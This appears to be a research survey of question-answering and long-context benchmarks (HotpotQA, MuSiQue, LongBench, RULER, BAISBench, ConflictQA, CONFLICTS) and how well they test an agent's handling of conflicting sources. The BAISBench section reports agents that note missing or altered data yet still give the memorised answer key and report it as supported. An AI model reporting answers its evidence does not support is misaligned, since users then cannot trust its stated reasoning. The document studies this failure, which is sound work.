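The model receives these two paragraphs shuffled together with eight distractors, which don't help to answer the question. Yang and colleagues found the distractors by searching Wikipedia for paragraphs with wording similar to the question's. Here they include paragraphs about a reserve for rare plants in northern France, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana and an island inhabited only by goats. In a harder version of the benchmark, the model has to find the right paragraphs among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

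One score requires an exact match with the answer key. Another, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's words that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Dwarf chimpanzee", a rarer old name that the bonobo paragraph also mentions, has one of two words right and scores 0.5. "Pygmy or dwarf chimpanzee" scores 0.67, because its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1. So if two sources gave different names, a model that listed both instead of choosing between them would get two thirds of the credit, more than a model that chose the wrong name.

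HotpotQA also scores whether a model identifies the supporting facts. A test of source conflicts could use the same method to check whether a model identifies the sentence that contradicts its answer.

### Getting the answer without combining facts

In the bonobo example, only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that a reader can ignore the nature reserve, look for an animal with a former name and still answer correctly. They built a model that reads each paragraph separately, estimates how likely it is to contain the answer, and answers from the most likely one. This model cannot combine facts from two paragraphs, but it reached an F1 of 67%, compared with about 70% for the best published system at the time.

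People could also answer many questions without seeing both supporting paragraphs. On 200 questions about linked articles, graduate students scored 87% with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82% with one of the two supporting paragraphs hidden. Min and colleagues examined 100 such questions and judged that only 27 required both paragraphs. For 35, one paragraph was enough because the distractors were too weak, and 26 contained more detail than a reader needed. Another eight asked for a single fact, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers. Questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, were harder to answer from one paragraph, and the model did little better than chance on those that required both.

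*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tested a model that scored each sentence independently of the others. For 57% of HotpotQA questions, the sentence it picked contained the answer, compared with 5% for a random choice. Chen and Durrett also made a multiple-choice version with ten options per question. A model given only the question and the options got 68% right, and one also given the documents got 70%. The wrong options were random names from the documents, so many were easy to rule out.

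Shortcuts matter for source conflicts because a model that skips a paragraph also misses any error in it. If the paragraph about the reserve wrongly said that it protects elephants, a model that just looks for an animal with a former name would still answer "pygmy chimpanzee" and get full marks without noticing the error.

Min and colleagues tried to block the shortcuts by choosing distractors that fooled their model. The model's F1 fell from 67% to 47%, but rose to 60% after they trained it on distractors of this kind.

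### How MuSiQue makes each step necessary

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) builds multi-hop questions from single-hop ones instead of asking crowdworkers to invent them. It joins two questions when the answer to one is a name that appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Longer questions have three or four steps.

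Joining questions into a chain doesn't ensure that a model will work through every step. If a model answers each step correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it answers all *k* steps correctly with probability *p*ᵏ. If it can answer the last step without the others with probability *r*, skipping them is more accurate whenever *r* exceeds *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, *p*ᵏ is about 0.66, so a model that can guess the last answer correctly 70% of the time does better by ignoring the first three steps.

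To keep *r* low, Trivedi and colleagues removed the connecting name from each follow-up question, leaving for example "Who succeeded ___?" They gave these questions to trained models with the right paragraph and nine distractors, and discarded those the models could still answer well, which left 26.5% of the follow-up questions. They also discarded opening questions that models could answer without any text. Each finished question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection, so a model can't recognize the useful paragraphs by their style.

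| Model's handicap | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from one paragraph (answer F1) | 64.8% | 32.0% |
| Never sees the question (F1 for finding the supporting paragraphs) | 67.6% | 0.0% |

The second row shows how much HotpotQA gave away, since a model could often find the supporting paragraphs without knowing what the question was.

Trivedi and colleagues also gave each of the roughly 25,000 questions an unanswerable version, with the same wording but with the answer to one of the steps missing from all 20 paragraphs. For the Namibian question, Nujoma's name might be missing. The model has to say whether the paragraphs are sufficient and answer only if they are. If it misjudges either version, it scores zero for the pair, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero overall. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score on the test questions dropped from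 35.7% to 2.3%, and the best full model's score dropped from 52.3% to 34.8%.

### LongBench and its successor

At ten paragraphs, HotpotQA's texts are short by current standards. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) combines 21 datasets in English and Chinese, with texts that average about 6,700 words in English and 13,400 characters in Chinese.

| Category | Datasets | What the model does |
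|---|---|---|
| Single-document questions | 4 | Answers questions about a story, paper or report |
| Multi-document questions | 4 | Combines several documents |
| Summarization | 4 | Summarizes reports, meetings or news |
| Learning from examples | 4 | Follows a pattern shown in many examples |
| Synthetic tasks | 3 | Counts or identifies passages |
| Code completion | 2 | Writes the next line of a program |

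LongBench's multi-document questions include 200 from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue. It replaces the single paragraphs with whole Wikipedia articles and adds more distractors to lengthen the context.

LongBench's news summarization task could include real conflicts between sources, because the model reads two to ten articles about the same event. Early reports of an earthquake, for example, often give different death tolls. But the score measures how closely the model's wording overlaps with a summary written by a person. If that summary gives one figure, the model gets no credit for explaining the disagreement.

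In PassageCount, one of the synthetic tasks, the model receives shuffled Wikipedia paragraphs, some repeated, and has to say how many distinct paragraphs there are. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered correctly in 4.5% of cases. An agent that can't recognize identical paragraphs in a long text is likely to count copies of a report as separate evidence. Even an agent that can recognize them may miss real copies, which are often reworded.

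In *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) replaced the collection with 503 new multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. They considered word-overlap scores unreliable and thought that too many existing questions let a model copy the answer from the text. Annotators wrote questions about documents they had read, and had to revise any question that three language models all answered correctly or that an expert reviewer solved within three minutes. Experts given 15 minutes per question answered 54% correctly. The best model at the time reached 58%, and guessing would give 25%.

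In a final check of 70 LongBench v2 questions, the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it involved any controversy, ambiguity or subjective judgment. This rule makes scoring reliable, but it would also exclude conflicts that the documents can't settle. It would still allow questions where weighing contradictory claims can lead to a definite answer. For example, 22 questions ask the model to identify the killer or the motive in a detective novel. Suspects in these novels lie, so the questions may come closer to testing how a model judges between conflicting claims than anything else in the four benchmarks. However, they make up only 4% of LongBench v2, and a model may remember a published novel. GPT-4o answered 40% of all the single-document questions correctly without the documents, compared with 49% when it had them.

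### Generated texts in RULER

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a program to generate its tests, so that their length and difficulty can be set exactly. Its 13 tasks fall into four groups.

In the retrieval tasks, the program hides a "needle" in a long text, such as a sentence that gives a "magic number" for a certain word, and the model must report the number. Harder versions hide several needles. In the tracing task, the model follows a value through a chain of variables. In the aggregation tasks, it identifies the most frequent words in a long list. Two question-answering tasks add distractors to HotpotQA and an older collection, SQuAD.

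One retrieval task gives several different magic numbers for the same word and requires the model to list them all. The sentences can all be true because each begins with "One of the special magic numbers". Without "one of", they would contradict each other, and the model would need a reason to prefer one.

Hsieh and colleagues averaged each model's scores on RULER's 13 tasks at each input length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They defined a model's effective context length as the greatest length at which its average exceeds 85.6%, the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 accepted 128,000 tokens, but its effective length was 64,000, because it scored 87.0% at that length and 81.2% at 128,000.

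This average, like the total scores of the agent benchmarks, can hide a complete failure on one task. A model that scores 0% on one task and 100% on the other 12 averages 12/13, or 92.3%, and passes.

### A variable with two values

A small version of the tracing task looks like this:

```
VAR X1 = 47
VAR X2 = X1
VAR Y1 = 4
VAR X3 = X2
VAR Y2 = Y1
```

The model has to find all variables with the value 47. The answer is X1, X2 and X3, because X1 is set to 47 directly, X2 takes its value from X1, and X3 takes its value from X2. Y1 and Y2 belong to a different chain. In the standard test, the model traces one chain of five variables, with filler such as "The grass is green" between the statements.

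Suppose X1 is the length of the outage described in the first section, X2 is the figure in the incident report, and X3 is the figure used to calculate refunds. The first statement comes from the monitoring log. At the end of the text, the manager on duty adds `VAR X1 = 4`. Which variables now have the value 47?

| How the model treats the manager's statement | Variables with the value 47 |
|---|---|
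| As a command in a program, which changes only X1 | X2, X3 |
| As a correction, which also changes whatever depends on X1 | None |
| As a mistake | X1, X2, X3 |

RULER doesn't raise this problem, because each variable receives its value once and no statement has an author. With the reliabilities from the first section, 47 is about 79% likely, so the third row is the best answer. If another line shows that the log's clock was faulty, that probability drops to 30% and the second row becomes the best. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the chain and consider where the statements come from.

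RULER's scorer would also need to change, because it checks only whether the expected items appear in the output. A model that listed all five variables in the original item would pass. A test could also be too easy if it applied the last-write rule, as MemoryAgentBench does in its multi-hop questions about overwritten facts.

### Distractors and conflicts

A distractor is irrelevant or incomplete, but it can be true along with everything else in the text. In the HotpotQA item, the paragraphs about the French plant reserve and the island of goats don't contradict the statement that the Lomako reserve protects bonobos. Conflicting sources are both relevant, but they cannot both be right. Replacing a distractor with a paragraph stating that the Lomako reserve exists solely to protect forest elephants would turn the item into a conflict.

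A system that is good at ignoring distractors would correctly keep both paragraphs about the reserve, but this ability doesn't help it choose between them. The one-paragraph model built by Min and colleagues, for example, compares paragraphs by how likely they are to contain an answer, and a false paragraph can contain one just as clearly as a true one. Choosing requires other information, such as who wrote each paragraph and how the writer could know. ConflictQA and later benchmarks supply documents that disagree.

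Finding and combining passages still matters for handling conflicts. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of finding each of two conflicting passages, it sees both only 64% of the time. The reason to distrust a source may also take two steps to find. For example, an engineer's note might say that the clock on server 3 was wrong, while a separate record shows that the outage log came from server 3. An agent that can't connect those facts will go on trusting the log. A poor score on MuSiQue or RULER therefore suggests that an agent will have trouble with conflicts, but an agent with a good score may still be unable to choose between sources.

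### Recent results

Most of the scores above come from models from 2018 to 2024 and are now out of date. On the LongBench v2 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 63.3% in 2025, about ten points above human experts working under a 15-minute limit. But Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report on 18 models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, found that the models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

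Models do well on newer tests at short lengths and low difficulty. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents with increasing amounts of information. At 8,000 tokens, most models scored above 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 96%. Scores diverged from about 32,000 tokens, and at greater lengths the leading models were two to three times as accurate as open-source models. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These did quite well on several basic versions of the tasks, but all the models' scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. Developers have since released stronger models.

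Researchers also use the older benchmarks to test new techniques. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) uses LongBench and RULER to test how well a model performs when it discards part of what it has stored about a long text. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses only the answerable questions in MuSiQue to study how models learn to combine steps. A high MuSiQue score may therefore not measure whether a model can tell that evidence is missing.

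### The six checks applied

| Check | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | LongBench and v2 | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Hardly | Hardly | By chance | No |
| Judgment | No | No | By chance | No |
| Arrival | No | No | No | No |
| Stability | No | No | No | No |
| Dependence | Weak | Better, but aging | Mixed | Mostly strong |
| Independence | No | No | Counts exact copies | Traces copied values |

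Ji and colleagues' description of a static environment with a single authority fits these benchmarks better than it fits the agent benchmarks. The texts are fixed, and the model usually has no reason to doubt them. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a comparison of memory tests, notes that no RULER task involves "a second interaction, an update, or a persistent store". The other benchmarks also score a single answer to each question, so they don't test whether a model would revise that answer or rightly keep it.

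The benchmarks differ most in how much a model depends on the supplied text to answer. When Trivedi and colleagues gave a model MuSiQue's questions without any text, its F1 was only 4.6%. But that model was small by current standards, and a newer one may well know some of the facts needed, such as who succeeded Sam Nujoma. A model can't know RULER's random numbers in advance, but Hsieh and colleagues found that some models still fell back on knowledge from training when texts were long. When asked for the most common words in a list, one model didn't count them and answered with words that are common in English, such as "the" and "a".

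RULER and LongBench each test part of what an agent needs to judge whether sources are independent. In RULER's variable tracking task, a model traces several variables back to one original value, much as an agent might trace five reports back to one witness. In LongBench's PassageCount task, a model counts repeated paragraphs only once. Neither task requires the model to use this information to decide how much to believe a claim.

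MuSiQue's unanswerable questions test the related skill of knowing when evidence is missing. An agent needs this skill when sources conflict and the text gives no way to choose between them. But a model that has learned to look for a missing step will not necessarily notice a contradiction, because the problem is then a step with two answers. Trivedi and colleagues' method could also test for this by adding a third version of each question, with an extra paragraph that contradicts one step, for example by naming a different successor to Nujoma. If that paragraph came from a clearly unreliable source in half of the questions and from the more reliable source in the other half, a model would have to judge the sources to do well.

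## Testing whether answers follow the data in BAISBench

One question in the biology benchmark BAISBench is which gene marked the endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a study of the human hamstring tendon. The agent receives the study's data and four options, and the answer key lists PECAM1. In 2026, two researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data and gave the file to an agent running Claude Opus 5.5. The agent wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left", and received full marks under BAISBench's scoring rule.

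In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) examined how often a correct answer depends on the data supplied with the question. They ran the same agents on original and altered files from two benchmarks.

*Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAISBench, which was built from published studies of single cells. A typical data file records how active each gene was in each of thousands of cells. For the part of the benchmark that Zhang and Li used, GPT-4o wrote 193 multiple-choice questions from the conclusions of 41 papers. A model's training data may have included those conclusions. In a test reported in *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbic, 2026), GPT-5 answered 53% of these questions correctly without any data.

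*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) uses simulated data for its 129 genetics problems to avoid published findings. An agent must calculate one or more quantities and passes only if all of them fall within a set tolerance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time.

### Why the original data are not enough

Suppose one agent analyses the tendon file and finds that PECAM1 is the marker, while another ignores the file and recalls the marker from a textbook. Both answer "PECAM1". A scorer that only compares the answer with the key must give both agents the same score.

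Reading the transcript is of limited help, because the second agent could also run the analysis and then write the answer it would have given anyway. An answer depends on the evidence only if different evidence would have led to a different answer. No score computed on the original file alone can establish that, so testing it requires changing the evidence and running the agent again.

### Editing the files

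Zhang and Li first fixed a reference statistic for each question, a calculation that determines the answer from the data. For the tendon question, the statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the gene with the largest difference is the answer. A single statistic could decide only 22 of the 193 questions. The original data did not support the answer key for four of those (in one case, the gene in the key was missing from the files), which left 18 questions from 13 studies.

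They then made three altered versions of each question's data:

- In the *null* version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. The answer should stay the same.
- In the *withdrawal*, they removed the evidence for the key, here by deleting PECAM1.
- In the *flip*, they made the data support another option. They swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a muscle stem cell marker, in every cell, so that PAX7 now looks like the endothelial marker.

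Zhang and Li recomputed the reference statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also passed all versions, including the original, through the same program, which removed saved analysis results and reset timestamps. Otherwise an agent might have found PECAM1 in an old results table or recognized an edited file by its date.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly on the original data and also responds properly to both the withdrawal and the flip. For *n* sets of matched runs, it can be written as:

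EGA = (1/*n*) × Σ *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if the answer on the original data is correct. *w*ᵢ is 1 if, after the withdrawal, the agent changes its answer or reports that the data do not support an answer. *f*ᵢ is 1 if the agent chooses the newly supported option after the flip. Each is otherwise 0, and a set earns no credit if any of the three is 0.

All 16 sets of runs on the tendon question began with the correct answer.

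| Agent | Sets of runs | Original | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Counts towards EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but reports that the data don't support an answer | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| All others | 11 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Accuracy is 16/16 and EGA is 3/16, or about 19%. Opus 5.5 is among the 11 because it reported that the data partially supported its answer, even though it had seen that the gene was missing.

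### What the agents did

Zhang and Li tested five models in three harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Code ran three Claude models, OpenAI's Codex CLI ran two GPT models, and Biomni, a harness for biomedical research, ran Claude Sonnet 5. Every run started afresh, had no web access, and used the same prompt for each version of a question. Claude Code and Codex CLI ran each version three times with each model, and Biomni ran it once.

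| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Score after withdrawal | Followed the flip | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 72% | 67% | 39% |

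The three models in Claude Code averaged 95% with the data and 83% without, so the data added only 12 points. After the withdrawal, they still scored 77% against the original key. Their average EGA was 41%. Null edits changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so chance doesn't explain the agents' responses to the other edits.

The 83% covers only the BAISBench questions Zhang and Li chose, which one calculation could decide. Many of these concern well-known marker genes. GPT-5's 53% covers a much broader set of questions, and Zhang and Li also tested newer models.

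Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest EGA, partly because it often changed its answer after a withdrawal without saying that evidence was missing. Under a stricter version of EGA that requires agents to say this, all agents scored between 17% and 28%.

EGA also gives somewhat too little credit to agents that eliminate options. If the data show that three of the four genes don't mark endothelial cells, and the question implies that one of the four does, choosing the deleted gene is a sound inference. Roughly a fifth of the correct runs fit this pattern, keeping the key after the withdrawal but following the flip. Even if EGA credited all of these runs, the Claude models' average could not exceed 61%, the share of runs that followed the flip.

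### Noticing without acting

After a withdrawal, the Claude models reported in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84% of those runs, they still gave the original answer, partly because the multiple-choice format offered no way to decline. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the models chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never on the original data. Their score after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%.

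The option helped much less with flips, where the data do support an answer. In one flip, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein, from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells. Sonnet found the change, decided that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from general knowledge. It received full marks, but an agent that followed the altered data would have scored zero.

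Agents also fail to act on what they notice when they have no familiar answer to rely on. Li and Ho describe models that spot a problem in the data but don't change the rest of the analysis to account for it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), agents gathered a result and then ignored it in 68% of the transcripts, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. That study drew on more than 25,000 runs, but it used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a language model labeled the steps. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open research problems, likewise describes agents that accept results despite contradictory evidence. *BlindToChange* (2026) reports a related failure in memory tests such as STALE, where systems identify the current state but act on the old one.

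### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore a flip because it can't analyse the data or because it trusts what it already knows. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions and their data. The Claude models' results changed as follows:

| | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
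| Followed the flip | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The models could evidently analyse the data, since their accuracy hardly fell when the names were hidden. Prior knowledge is therefore a likely reason why they ignored so many flips. It should also have made them follow the flip less often where they had answered correctly without data, but across all 18 questions they followed it in 62% of those runs and 57% of the others. The experiment with hidden names is stronger evidence than this comparison because it tests the same questions with and without usable prior knowledge.

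The four GeneBench-Pro problems support the same conclusion. On one, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 from the original data and −1.87 after Zhang and Li swapped the patient and control groups. Its estimate followed the change in the data exactly, but it failed both times because the correct values were 2.40 and −2.40. Overall, the Claude models' answers changed in step with the flipped data in 53% of cases, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). Imprecise analysis seems to have limited the models more than any failure to follow the data did.

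### When keeping the old answer is reasonable

A biologist who saw PAX7 in the place of PECAM1 might well suspect a labeling error, because prior knowledge is evidence too. Suppose 1% of files have these two genes swapped. The flipped file is then 99 times as likely if PAX7 is the true marker as if PECAM1 is. An agent that starts 99.9% sure of PECAM1 has prior odds of 999 to 1. The file reduces these to about 10 to 1, so the agent should still be 91% sure of PECAM1. An agent that starts 90% sure should end up about 8% sure and switch to PAX7.

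The suspicion would also be correct, because Zhang and Li did swap the values. The wording of the tendon question also favours the old answer, because it asks which marker "was used" in the study, and editing a copy of the data doesn't change what the original researchers did. PAX7 would indisputably have been the right answer if the question had asked which gene has the endothelial pattern in the supplied file.

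This defence applies to only some of the runs. Most agents that kept the old answer after a flip never mentioned a conflict, although only 13% of these runs reported that the data fully supported their answer. Agents were only slightly more likely to follow flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types (67%, compared with 61% overall). These proportions vary between samples, so textbook knowledge gives little reason to reject a change. Hiding the names can't show how much of the resistance was reasonable, because it removes both justified suspicion of an error and unjustified attachment to a familiar answer.

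The sample is also small. Zhang and Li built and checked every edit by hand, and repeating runs doesn't increase the number of questions beyond 18. The 95% interval for how often Opus follows flips is 39% to 80%, and for Sonnet it is 30% to 74%. The gap between accuracy and EGA is large for every agent, but the ranking of the agents is uncertain.

### From separate runs to revision

In Zhang and Li's experiment, the agent that sees the flipped file has never seen the original or given an answer. The comparison therefore tests whether answers depend on evidence, not whether an agent revises a conclusion it has already reached.

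A model can be much less likely to change its answer when that answer is on record. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked a small model, Gemma 3 12B, about the latitudes of cities and then showed it advice presented as another model's. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. Earlier work can have a similar effect. In Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), *Experience Rot*, agents used a software tool whose interface had changed without notice. With complete documentation available, agents new to the tool succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, but agents that had used the old version succeeded in only 26% to 49%. Separate runs may therefore overstate how responsive agents would be in the middle of a job. They could also understate it, since Kumaran and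 colleagues found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, propose changing the evidence during a task and checking whether the agent revises the part of its hypothesis that the new evidence contradicts. This would distinguish a revision from a lucky second guess. *Compiled Agency* (2026) shows that such a comparison is practical. Its harness pauses a coding agent's session and continues it in two branches that differ only in the test data the agent receives. With Claude Fable 5, the branch with fresh test data produced the better program in all nine completed pairs. Zhang and Li's files could serve the same purpose if an agent first answered from the original file and then received a null, withdrawn or flipped version.

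### Adding edited versions to other benchmarks

Any benchmark with a fixed answer key could use the same edits if its designers can work out the correct answer for each altered version. For the outage report, they could reorder the files, delete the log, or swap the durations given in the log and the messages. An agent that still entered 47 minutes after the swap would have to justify that answer. A script could easily replace the numbers in RULER, while SWE-bench would need new hidden tests for each changed bug report.

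When the evidence changes, the scoring has to change too. When Zhang and Li kept BAISBench's original key, a run that followed a flip in the data had an 11% chance of outscoring one that didn't. Having a language model grade the transcripts against the same key did no better (12%). The figure rose to 83% when they told the model that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer.

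### The six checks applied

| Check | BAISBench | BAISBench with edited data | GeneBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | By chance | Between data and prior knowledge | In some problems |
| Judgment | Hardly | No, the file always wins | In some problems |
| Arrival | No | No | No |
| Stability | No | Across separate runs | No |
| Dependence | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Independence | No | No | In at least one problem |

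The edits make BAISBench a good test of whether an agent's answers depend on the data, but not of whether the agent can judge which source to trust. A flip conflicts with a model's parametric knowledge, as the documents in ConflictQA can, and EGA always counts the file as right, so an agent that believed every file without question could score 100%. To require judgment, the designers could add flips with a credible note that someone had mislabeled two genes, in which case the agent should keep the original answer.

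GeneBench-Pro comes closer to requiring such judgment. In one problem, six measurements track the same protein, and two of them don't fit the others. GPT-5.5 averaged all six, while GPT-5.6 Sol correctly left out those two. Another problem requires the agent to count linked genetic markers once when they come from the same inherited stretch of DNA, much as it should count a copied report once. But in a third problem, a reviewer objected that two sequencing methods gave contradictory evidence, and Li and Ho responded by specifying which method to use. As in GAIA, that made the answer easier to check but meant the agent no longer had to choose between sources.

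## ConflictQA and later tests with documents that disagree

Zhang and Li swapped two genes in a data file, which made the file contradict what the models remembered. Three years earlier, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described a similar experiment with text. The experiment recorded what a model believed and then gave it a passage that contradicted the belief. Ji and colleagues partly exempt the paper's dataset, ConflictQA, from their criticism of existing benchmarks. Later benchmarks use documents that contradict one another, and some leave an agent to find the contradictions while it searches the web.

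### Finding out what a model believes

ConflictQA takes its questions from two older collections. PopQA asks for single facts about people, places and works, and StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Xie and colleagues made a separate set of items for each model, in four steps:

1. They ask the model a question without any documents and have it write down the background to its answer. Asked who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, the model answers "Demis Hassabis" and explains how he founded and led the company.
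2. They replace the answer with another of the same kind, here Jeff Dean, and have ChatGPT write a passage that supports it.
3. A separate language model checks that each passage supports its answer.
4. They show the model its own passage and ask again. If the answer changes, they drop the question, because the model's belief was not firm.

For GPT-4, this left 9,544 questions from PopQA and 1,356 from StrategyQA. In the experiments, the model sees one or more passages and chooses between its own answer, the counter-answer and "uncertain". If it chooses its own answer *m* times and the counter-answer *c* times, its memorization ratio is

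*M* = *m* / (*m* + *c*)

The ratio leaves out "uncertain" answers. A model that answers "uncertain" 90 times out of 100, keeps its answer six times and switches four times has a ratio of 60%, the same as a model that never answers "uncertain" and keeps its answer 60 times out of 100.

A high ratio can also be good or bad, because the model's own answer may be right or wrong. Without documents, GPT-4 answered 49% of the PopQA questions incorrectly. In one item, the model's own answer names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, while the opposing passage correctly names Otto Preminger. In another, the model correctly gives Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France, while the opposing passage gives Néma. The model should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second, but keeping it raises the ratio in both.

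### Two findings from 2023

In earlier experiments, researchers made counter-evidence by replacing a name in an existing text. This can produce sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Models tended to ignore such sentences, but coherent passages were much more persuasive. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA for different mixtures of evidence.

| Passages that support the model's own answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
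|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| 1 of 3 | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| 1 of 2 | 43% | 65% | 58% |
| 2 of 3 | 86% | 91% | 84% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 92% |

The models almost always gave up their answers when all the evidence contradicted those answers, even though ChatGPT had made up the passages. They kept their answers far more often when they were given evidence both for and against them. Xie and colleagues describe this as a strong confirmation bias.

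The evidence for that bias is mixed. When each side had one passage, ChatGPT chose its own answer in only 43% of cases, while a reader with no opinion would choose it half the time. GPT-4 did favour its own answer, and kept it half the time even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. This can be reasonable. GPT-4's own answers were right about half the time, while a name substituted at random is seldom right, so its own answer was usually the better choice when the evidence was equal.

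The order of the passages affected some models' answers, though it should not have. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 83% of the time when that passage came last. GPT-4's rate barely changed (61% and 63%).

These results describe models from 2023 and do not apply to current ones. Zhang and Li's Claude models, for example, often didn't follow an altered file even though it was the only evidence. The comparison is loose because a data file differs from a fluent passage, but models evidently don't accept everything they are given.

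*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark, also called ConflictQA, that tests conflicts between text and a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The model Qwen3-8B scored an F1 of 86% when the evidence was consistent, and 22% or 76% when it conflicted, depending on the kind of conflict.

### Conflicts with memory and conflicts between documents

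A document can contradict what a model learned in training, or it can contradict another document. ConflictQA combines both kinds of conflict when it shows passages for both sides, because one passage restates the model's memory. If only memory and documents disagree, a benchmark's designers can count the documents as right, and the score measures how much the model relies on them. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) takes this approach, testing whether systems still report what a document collection supports when it contradicts what they learned in training. If the documents contradict each other, the model can't follow all of them, so the designers must define a good response some other way.

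Such conflicts are common in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and gives them to a model with the question. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, by Liu, Ning and colleagues, reports that as many as 25% of unambiguous questions return conflicting text when searched on Google.

An agent can sometimes respond well without choosing between conflicting documents. For example, someone might ask, "How long was Atlas down last night?" when one document gives four minutes and another gives 47.

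| What the two documents are | Right response |
|---|---|
| Two copies of a status page, one saved four minutes into the outage and one saved at the end | Choose 47 minutes |
| Records of two services that share the name Atlas, a web shop and a payroll system | Distinguish: 47 minutes for the shop, four for payroll |
| Estimates by two engineers who had no log, worked from different traces and still disagree | Report both estimates and why they differ |

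The question and the two figures are the same each time. A scorer that looks only for "47 minutes" would work for the status pages but would reward false certainty about the engineers' estimates. A model that always replies "four or 47 minutes" would be wrong about the status pages and wouldn't tell the user which Atlas was down for how long.

### Types of conflict in CONFLICTS

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built the CONFLICTS benchmark on this idea. It has 458 questions from existing datasets, each with about nine Google results. Two annotators with linguistic training read the results for each question, labeled the type of conflict and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the label. The type determines what counts as a good response. The last two columns show the share of good responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode.

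| Type | Questions | Expected response | Ordinary prompt | Type given in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt | 78% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers, but not as a debate | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarize the dispute neutrally | 36% | 88% |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the current source | 74% | 80% |
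| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source | (counted with outdated) | (counted with outdated) |

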